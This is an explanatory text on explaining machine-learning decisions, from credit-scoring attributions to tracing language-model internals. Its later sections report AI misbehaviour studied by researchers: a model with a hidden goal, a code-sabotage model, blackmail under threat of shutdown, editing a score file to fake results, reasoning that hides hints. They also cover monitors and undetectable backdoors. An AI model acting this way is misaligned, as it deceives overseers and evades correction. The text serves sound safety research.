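Many counterfactuals can be true at once, and choosing among them is difficult. The applicant in the example has two, and if the lender tells her only about income, she won't learn that she could pay off some debt instead. Which counterfactual is "closest" depends on how the program compares £1,000 of income with a year in a job. Without further limits, the program may also suggest something impossible, such as being younger. Each counterfactual is about the model that refused her, so if the lender retrains the model before she applies again, she may reduce her debt as advised and still be refused.

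### Baselines and correlated inputs

The Shapley formula gives a unique answer only after someone has chosen the baseline, and this choice can change which reason comes first, as the two comparisons in the scorecard example showed.

Correlated inputs raise a further problem, because a program has to substitute values for the features it leaves out. Suppose a model scores applicants on income alone, giving 0.80 for a high income and 0.40 for a low one. Half of the applicants have a high income and half have a low one, so the average score is 0.60. The model also receives a postcode, which it ignores, but in this town everyone with a low income lives in the same postcode. An applicant from there scores 0.40.

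One version of the method fills in missing features at random, regardless of the ones it keeps. Postcode then has no effect, and income gets the full −0.20. Another version fills them in with values that are realistic given the ones it keeps. The postcode then indicates a low income, so knowing either feature is enough to predict a score of 0.40, and each gets −0.10.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a choice between explaining the model and explaining patterns in the data. Explaining the model seems the only safe option for a US lender, because Regulation B requires reasons that the system actually scored. But this approach also runs the model on combinations of inputs that hardly exist, such as a high income in the poorest postcode. The model had no such examples in training, so its scores for them may mean little.

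### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 of them said that different methods often gave them conflicting explanations of the same prediction.

The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets, including one of German credit applications. Among other things, they measured what share of the top features two methods had in common, and whether the methods agreed on the order of the features and the direction of each effect. The methods often disagreed, more about the order of the top features than about which features they were. In a further study, data scientists who saw conflicting explanations mostly resolved the conflict by rules of thumb, such as preferring the method they knew best.

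Methods can disagree without any of them being broken. In the example, LIME and the Shapley formula can give different numbers for the same four scores because they measure slightly different things. The danger is that a lender that wants to avoid naming an embarrassing factor can try several methods and baselines, then report a result that leaves it out.

### Explanations that hide the model

A dishonest developer can also build a model that discriminates openly but still receives an innocent explanation, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. Both methods query the model with artificial applications, which often look unlike real ones. The researchers built models that detected the difference and used race or sex to decide real cases, but a harmless feature to decide artificial ones. LIME and SHAP then reported the harmless feature because it determined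 most of the outputs they had collected. The deception worked on data about criminal defendants, local crime rates and credit applications, and was more reliable against LIME than against SHAP.

An auditor can respond by testing the model on real applications or on pairs that differ only in the suspect feature. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) describes a defence that looks for signs that a model treats the artificial records differently from real ones.

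*How to Safely Discard Features Based on Aggregate SHAP Values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) examines a related weakness. It proves that a feature can have a SHAP value of zero for every real applicant even though the model clearly depends on it, because the model's behaviour on unrealistic combinations of inputs can cancel out the feature's effect. The proposed remedy is to average the values over those combinations as well, so that a small average does show that the feature hardly matters. An auditor can use this average to check whether a model uses sex at all, but it doesn't explain to an applicant why the model refused her.

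CK's case was a simpler version of the problem. The information she received showed good credit, but the decision treated her as if her credit were bad. She could notice this only because the score so obviously contradicted the refusal. An applicant who receives a plausible but false list of reasons has no such clue, so it matters that European regulators and courts can demand the information that companies withhold.

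An explanation can fail even when nobody is dishonest. Many methods explain an image classifier's decision with a *saliency map*, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested such maps by replacing a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards. This destroyed what the classifier had learned, so a map that explained its decisions should have changed completely. The maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, barely changed when the later layers were random. They still traced the object's outlines, much as an edge detector does without any training. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test.

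Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) criticise the design of this experiment in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. They point out that much of the original signal survives when only the later layers are random, so some similarity between the maps is expected. They conclude that the test can't rank methods by quality. It still works as a minimum requirement, since a map that stays the same when every weight is random can't be explaining the weights.

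### What no attribution can show

Better software would not remove all of these problems. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) that a class of methods can do no better than guessing at some of the questions people most want answered. These methods have two of Shapley's four properties. They are *complete*, meaning the shares add up to the difference from the baseline, and *linear*, meaning the shares for a sum of models are the sums of the shares for each model.

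A model with one input is enough to show the idea. At the baseline income of 0.6 the score is 0.70, and at the applicant's income of 0.3 it is 0.40. Completeness forces every such method to give income −0.30, whatever the model does in between. Here are two possibilities:

| Income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, model A | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Score, model B | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

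A small rise in income leads to approval under model A and halves the score under model B. The explanation is the same for both, so the applicant can't use it to tell whether a small rise would help. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a statistical test, in which someone uses the attribution to decide whether the score rises as income increases slightly from the applicant's level. For sufficiently flexible models, including ordinary neural networks, the chance of correctly answering "yes" and the chance of correctly answering "no" can't be guaranteed to add up to more than 1, which is the total for someone who answers by flipping a coin.

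The theorem is about the worst case. In many credit models, the score rises steadily with income, and a developer can force it to. Model B is then impossible, and the sign of the attribution becomes informative. Shapley values still measure what made this applicant's score lower than the baseline, but the theorem undermines basing advice on that measurement.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model to find out. To learn whether an income of 0.4 would be enough, the lender can enter 0.4. This takes one run of the model, whereas SHAP takes many and can't answer the question.

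Applicants would like an attribution method to always point to a change that would help them, and to give nearly identical explanations to nearly identical people. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2023) proves that no single method can do both for every model.

### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* that lenders and courts should avoid this problem by using models people can understand directly. An explanation that matched a model in every case could replace it. If the explanation matches in only 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong about one person in ten, and nobody can tell which people those are. She also points out that a person can spot a typing error in a short list of factors,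 whereas an error among dozens of inputs to a secret model may go unnoticed and keep someone in prison.

Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. A computer found a rule that is about as accurate and fits in one sentence. It predicts a new arrest within two years for anyone with more than three previous offences, men aged 18 to 20, and people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences. Being short does not make the rule fairer, and its use of sex would be unlawful in a US credit decision, but everyone can see that use and argue about it.

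For tables of meaningful quantities, such as income and debt, the evidence mostly favours Rudin against the usual objection that simple models are less accurate. An early study, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), predicted deaths from pneumonia with a *generalised additive model*, which has one curve for each input and adds up their heights. This version also allowed for pairs of inputs. In 85.8 per cent of comparisons between a patient who died and one who survived, it gave the patient who died a higher risk. The figure was 84.6 per cent for a random forest, a standard method whose results are hard to interpret.

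The curves also showed a dangerous mistake. The model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, because hospitals had treated them so intensively that they survived more often. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have sent home patients who needed that care. Doctors could see the error in the model and remove it. Finding the similar oddity about job tenure in the lender's network took a calculation.

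Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*. They tested seven kinds of additive model against seven other common methods on 20 datasets, in 68,500 runs, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. This is good evidence for tables, but the runs came too early to include a stronger method. *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of TabPFN, a large pre-trained network, that beat the strongest earlier methods by a wide margin on tables of up to 10,000 rows. For images and text, no interpretable model comes close to a large network in accuracy.

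A small difference in accuracy can matter to a large lender. If an interpretable model is right half a percentage point less often, a bank with a million applications a year makes 5,000 more mistakes. Some people who would have repaid would be refused loans because the bank chose a model that is easier to explain.

The four scores in the earlier example show how such mistakes arise. A model that simply adds one amount for income and one for debt can't reproduce them. The closest it can get, if all four cases count equally, is this:

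| Income | Debt | Network's score | Additive model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Low | Ordinary | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary | High | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Low | High | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The additive model is easy to explain, since low income always lowers the prediction by 0.30 and high debt always lowers it by 0.20. But at a cut-off of 0.50, it also refuses people with low income and ordinary debt, whom the network would approve. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether they would repay.

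If the model also includes a term for the combination of income and debt, it matches the network exactly. The lender can print all four scores, and the applicant can see from them that correcting either problem would be enough. But with 30 inputs there are 435 such pairs, and a model that used them all would be nearly as hard to read as the network it replaced, so developers keep only the few pairs that improve the predictions most.

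## Tracing one answer inside a language model

An additive credit model can fit on one page, but nobody has a model that is that easy to read and also writes text as well as a large network. To learn why a language model gave an answer, researchers therefore have to examine the network itself. In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers that do this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to particular answers.

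### From one prompt to a graph

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and updates the list in a series of layers. A typical layer has an *attention* step, which copies information from earlier tokens, and a block of *neurons*, which work much like h₁ and h₂ in the lender's network. Researchers can read the value of any neuron but can rarely tell what it stands for, because most neurons respond to several unrelated subjects. A likely reason is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons.

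Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network to imitate the neuron blocks with units that are easier to name. They call these units *features*, which here means values inside the model, not entries on an application form. The training minimises a sum of two terms:

```
error in imitating the blocks  +  λ × penalty for active features
```

The penalty keeps most features at zero on any one token, and a rarely active feature tends to respond to one recognisable subject. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the imitation worse. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. People name a feature by reading the passages where it is most active.

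The researchers then run one prompt and record the active features. Because the replacement imitates the original model imperfectly, they add the difference back as *error nodes*, which are numbers that nobody can interpret. They also copy the original's *attention patterns*, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. With these corrections, the replacement gives exactly the original's output for this prompt, though it may compute that output differently.

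Next, they calculate how strongly each feature influenced each later one. With the attention patterns fixed, the contributions to a feature simply add up, so there is no joint effect to divide, as there was between income and debt in the refused loan. Each contribution is the activity of the earlier feature multiplied by a weight. Here is an example with invented numbers, for a prompt about the state that contains Dallas:

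```
Dallas → Texas                2.0 × 1.5 = 3.0    75%
state → Texas                 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5    12.5%
error node → Texas                        0.5    12.5%
activity of Texas                         4.0

Texas → say Austin            4.0 × 0.5 = 2.0    50%
say a capital → say Austin    1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2    30%
Dallas → say Austin           2.0 × 0.4 = 0.8    20%
activity of say Austin                    4.0
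```

Dallas influences "say Austin" along two paths. The direct one supplies 20 per cent, and the one through Texas supplies 75 per cent of 50 per cent, or 37.5 per cent, which makes 57.5 per cent in total. If A is the table of all such shares, the total influence along paths of every length is

```
B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I
```

where I is the identity matrix. The full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so a program removes the nodes with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. The result is an *attribution graph*. It often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, and the researchers group related features by hand to get a diagram that people can follow.

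The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers suppress or add features in the original and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Haiku correctly completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence or worked out the state and then its capital. Lindsey and colleagues found both kinds of path in the graph. In one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". In the other, connections run directly from Dallas to Austin.

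When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, activity in the Texas features fell, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

In the most informative test, the researchers replaced the intermediate step. They took features for California from a second prompt, about the state containing Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained "Dallas", so the answer must have depended on the internal representation of the state. Some substitutes that weren't US states also worked, but the researchers had to add their features more strongly.

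### 36 + 59

When Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph contains two parallel sets of paths. One estimates the size of the answer, using features for a number near 36 and a number near 60, and arrives at a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits, through a feature that responds to a 6 and a 9 and promotes answers that end in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

Interventions support this account. Suppressing the features for the final 6 made the model answer 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into this neat result, because suppressing those for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that the same logic predicts.

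The feature for a 6 and a 9 is also active in texts that contain no sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year of publication, because the volume number plus 1959 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for two 9s, the predicted year changed to 1998.

When asked how it got 95, Haiku wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues traced the sum again within this conversation and found the same parallel paths as before, with no sign of the method Haiku had described. The explanation did not match the computation because the model learned the two separately. It learned to explain addition from the many explanations by people in its training data, and it learned to add by being adjusted until its answers were right. A log that stored the model's explanation would contain a correct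 method of addition that the model had not used.

### Written reasoning and planted hints

That explanation came after the answer and so couldn't have affected it. Many newer models write out their reasoning before answering, which can influence the answer because each new token depends on the earlier ones. Such reasoning is *faithful* if it describes what determined the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues traced examples of both kinds. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, Haiku's written steps matched the graph, which contained the square root of 64. Another problem required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out that the answer was 4. Haiku presented 0.8 as the cosine it had calculated, but the graph shows that it had divided the user's 4 by 5. (With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.76.) When the researchers changed the suggested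 answer, Haiku's written steps changed to reach the new one. In the square-root problem, a false suggestion did not change the final answer.

Tracing takes too long for a large sample, but a faster test needs only the text the model writes. A researcher asks the model each multiple-choice question with and without a hint, then selects the cases in which the hint changed the answer. If the hint changed 20 answers and the written reasoning mentions it in five of those cases, the faithfulness rate is 25 per cent.

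Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint, and Young (2026) reports their results in *Lie to Me*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a long explanation is not evidence of a faithful one. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time.

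Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 of the 41,832 runs. Faithfulness, the share of those cases in which the model acknowledged the hint, ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted faithfulness better than model size did. Even when the hint was an answer suggested by the user, the models acknowledged it in only 53.9 per cent of cases.

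These rates depend heavily on how the cases are classified. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall figures up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and for suggested answers two of the classifiers agreed little more than they would by chance. Young set the temperature to 0, but a language model can still give different answers to identical requests, so in some of the selected cases the answer may have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint. The range across models is too wide for either problem to explain, but a difference of a few points between two models means little.

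A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. The final answers may instead omit it because they are short and leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, a company that logs only the answers will lose most of the acknowledgements.

The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports contradictions in models' answers to ordinary test questions. For example, a model may answer yes to both "Is A larger than B?" and "Is B larger than A?", with a plausible argument each time. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and the pattern suggests that the model was inclined towards "yes" before it gave any reasons. Models trained to reason at length did better,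 but their stated reasoning still wasn't entirely faithful.

Baker and colleagues, whom Young cites, argue that a model's written reasoning can reveal dangerous behaviour to a monitor even when it doesn't describe the model's calculations exactly. If a model writes that it will edit the test file to get a better score, a program can raise an alarm, whatever else the text leaves out. But the absence of such a sentence is only weak evidence that the model is behaving well. Another study that Young cites found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time, so a high rate for one kind of hint doesn't imply a high rate for another.

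### What the graphs leave out

Attribution graphs don't rely on the model's own account, but they are incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases and said that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model did.

One reason is that the imitation is imperfect. For Haiku, the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent, so roughly a fifth of what the neuron blocks compute ends up in error nodes. The share can be much larger on unusual text. One user disguised a request for password-stealing software with misspellings and random capitals, and Haiku refused. Almost every node on the disguised words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal.

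Because the graph holds the attention patterns fixed, it also doesn't explain why the model attended to some words rather than others. Haiku was asked in which year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it chose B. The graph traces this answer to features on the option the model had picked out as correct, but it doesn't show how the model picked out 1945, which depends on attention. Likewise, in the cosine example, the graph shows that Haiku used the suggested 4, but not why it gave the suggestion any weight.

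The graphs also show only active features, although an inactive one can be just as important. In Haiku, features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Haiku therefore names the sport of the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines to name one for Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers switched on the features for a known answer, the model claimed that Batkin plays chess. The graph for Jordan alone does not show the suppressed features, so the researchers had to compare the two prompts to find this mechanism.

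Researchers can also mislabel features. In the arithmetic example, Ameisen and colleagues could check a feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and they found that they had mislabelled some features when they relied on examples of text. They had taken the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 to be one for any sum that ends in 5. Researchers can't check a feature labelled "harmful request" on every possible input in this way.

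Reading a graph also takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Lindsey and colleagues estimate one to two hours for the overall picture when the method works, and longer for the tests. A lender that used a language model to refuse 400 applicants a day, and spent two hours tracing each refusal, would need 100 analysts working eight-hour days. At the published success rate, they would produce satisfying accounts of about 100 of those refusals. Real applications would also be much longer than the prompts in the papers.

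### What an intervention establishes

An intervention shows that changing something inside the model changes the output, which is much better evidence of a cause than a correlation. The researchers also chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust them to fit the results. But a successful intervention doesn't show that the graph contains every cause. In the loan example, giving the applicant ordinary debt would have reversed the refusal, but her low income had also contributed to it.

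Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a secret goal, which was to exploit the known biases of reward models. Reward models score a language model's replies during training. One of these biases favoured chocolate in recipes, even where it was unsuitable. Training also penalised the model for mentioning the biases, so asking it about its goal was of little use. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature inside the model that represented the biases. The feature was active in all 100 short prompts laid out as a conversation with an assistant, but in only one of the 100 when they removed that layout.

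Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "chocolate". Suppressing the features for the biases changed this to "vegetables", although the graph shows that they contributed only weakly to "chocolate". Ordinary recipe features, such as those for herbs, had stronger connections to "chocolate", and training had apparently built in these connections as a separate habit. The weak contribution from the bias features was still enough to decide the answer, so the successful intervention alone would not have revealed most of what produced it.

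The tests are also much coarser than the graphs. A graph predicts the effect of each feature on every other, but the researchers usually change a whole group of features at once, often by more than the model ever would, and choose the range of layers where the change has the largest effect. Some predicted effects are certain to appear because of how they intervene, so they give most weight to changes in the model's output. When Ameisen and colleagues checked the graphs' detailed predictions more systematically, the predictions were reasonably good a few layers after the change and much worse many layers later.

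### Reading words from the middle of the model

In May 2025, Anthropic released its tracing software for models with public weights (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*). Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode then repeated and extended the work and published the results on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models. Outsiders can therefore check the basic method on models whose weights they have, but not on Haiku.

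In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a different method, the *Jacobian lens*, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens needs no replacement model. It takes the internal values at some layer and lists the words those values make the model more likely to write, now or later.

To build the lens, a program calculates how a tiny change in each internal value would alter the values in the final layer. It averages this effect over many positions in 1,000 prompts. For example, suppose that raising one internal value by 0.01 raises the final score for "spider" by 0.02 in one prompt and 0.04 in another. The average effect is 3 per unit, so if that value is 2 in a new prompt, it adds 6 to the lens's score for "spider". In general, leaving out a rescaling step:

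```
J     = average of  ∂(final values) / ∂(values at this layer)
words = softmax(W J h)
```

Here h is the list of internal values, W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final values into word scores, and softmax converts those scores into probabilities. Averaging over many prompts separates a general tendency to produce a word from how the model uses that word in one particular sentence.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises the experiments. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answers 8, and the lens lists "spider" at intermediate layers although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changes the answer to 6, which is the same kind of evidence as the swap of Texas for California. The researchers also replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China"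 in four questions, and the answers changed to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. Claude therefore used the same internal representation of the country to answer all four.

In another test, the researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. The patterns that the lens detects account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed them, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

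So the lens covers a small part of the model that is important for some tasks and irrelevant to others. It lists only single-token concepts, at least in its basic form, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. It also doesn't show how one word on the list led to the next, which an attribution graph tries to do. But the lens is much easier to use, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

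### Easier networks and simpler tools

Because ordinary networks are hard to trace, some researchers have trained networks that are easier to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a small model's weights to zero during training. They could then isolate compact mechanisms for simple tasks, such as closing quoted text in a program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Such networks need far more computation than ordinary ones to reach a given level of ability, so they can't yet replace large commercial models.

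Others have questioned whether named features are the right units. The most common tool for finding them is the *sparse autoencoder*, which learns to rebuild a model's internal values from a few active features at a time. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that it had used such features to detect harmful requests. The features worked less well than a linear probe, the kind of weighted sum that Anthropic's filter uses, on requests unlike the training examples. The team then gave its work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

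Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their features, which are often too specific. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active in all of them. They found none, because each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the model writes the word. An alarm tied to one feature could therefore miss the same behaviour in a different context.

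### When internal values reveal more than the output

An audit of internal values is most useful when it finds something the model's text conceals. Anthropic gives several examples from the Jacobian lens. In one, researchers examined a model that colleagues had trained to write subtly sabotaged code. At the start of the model's replies to ordinary programming requests, the lens listed "fake", "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud", even where the code looked unremarkable. The lens listed no such words for an unmodified model.

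In a second example, researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an email assistant that learns an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model never threatened blackmail, so an examiner who read only its replies would have found nothing wrong. But before it wrote anything, the lens listed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, the model threatened blackmail in some of the runs. Its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test. Suppressing patterns can also disturb a model in unintended ways, so the experiment does not establish how it would behave in a real office.

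The third example comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in 2026. The model was asked to improve a system's performance score, but it edited the score file instead of the system. While the model was writing the false figures, the lens's output included "manipulation". The internal values mainly add evidence about intent. A policy gate that protected the score file would have blocked the edit without needing those values.

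The sabotage and blackmail cases are evidence that internal values can predict behaviour that reading the outputs misses, but they don't establish how often this works. An operator who wanted to use the lens as an alarm would need to know its error rates on ordinary traffic. If "secretly" also appeared on 1 per cent of harmless programming requests, perhaps because the user was writing a spy game, a million such requests would cause 10,000 false alarms. Finding nothing would prove even less, and Lindsey and colleagues say the same of attribution graphs, which they think would very likely miss an important hidden process.

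Better tools cannot remove this limit entirely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains certain simple kinds of network can plant a behaviour that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights.

### Monitors that read internal values

At least one filter for a commercial model, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, already uses the model's internal values, through a linear probe. The probe's developers fitted its weights to examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. It produces one score and doesn't use named features or an attribution graph.

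Most of the published error figures are for the probe and the larger classifier combined. Together they refused 0.05 per cent of real traffic, but this figure doesn't measure the share of forbidden replies that get past the probe.

This monitor takes little compute because it reads internal values, but its verdicts are no easier to explain. If the probe flags a chemistry teacher's question, an engineer can list the internal values that raised the score, but still has to find out what those values represent. As with the guard on TaxiNet's images, the operator also has to refit the probe and remeasure its errors every time the model is retrained.
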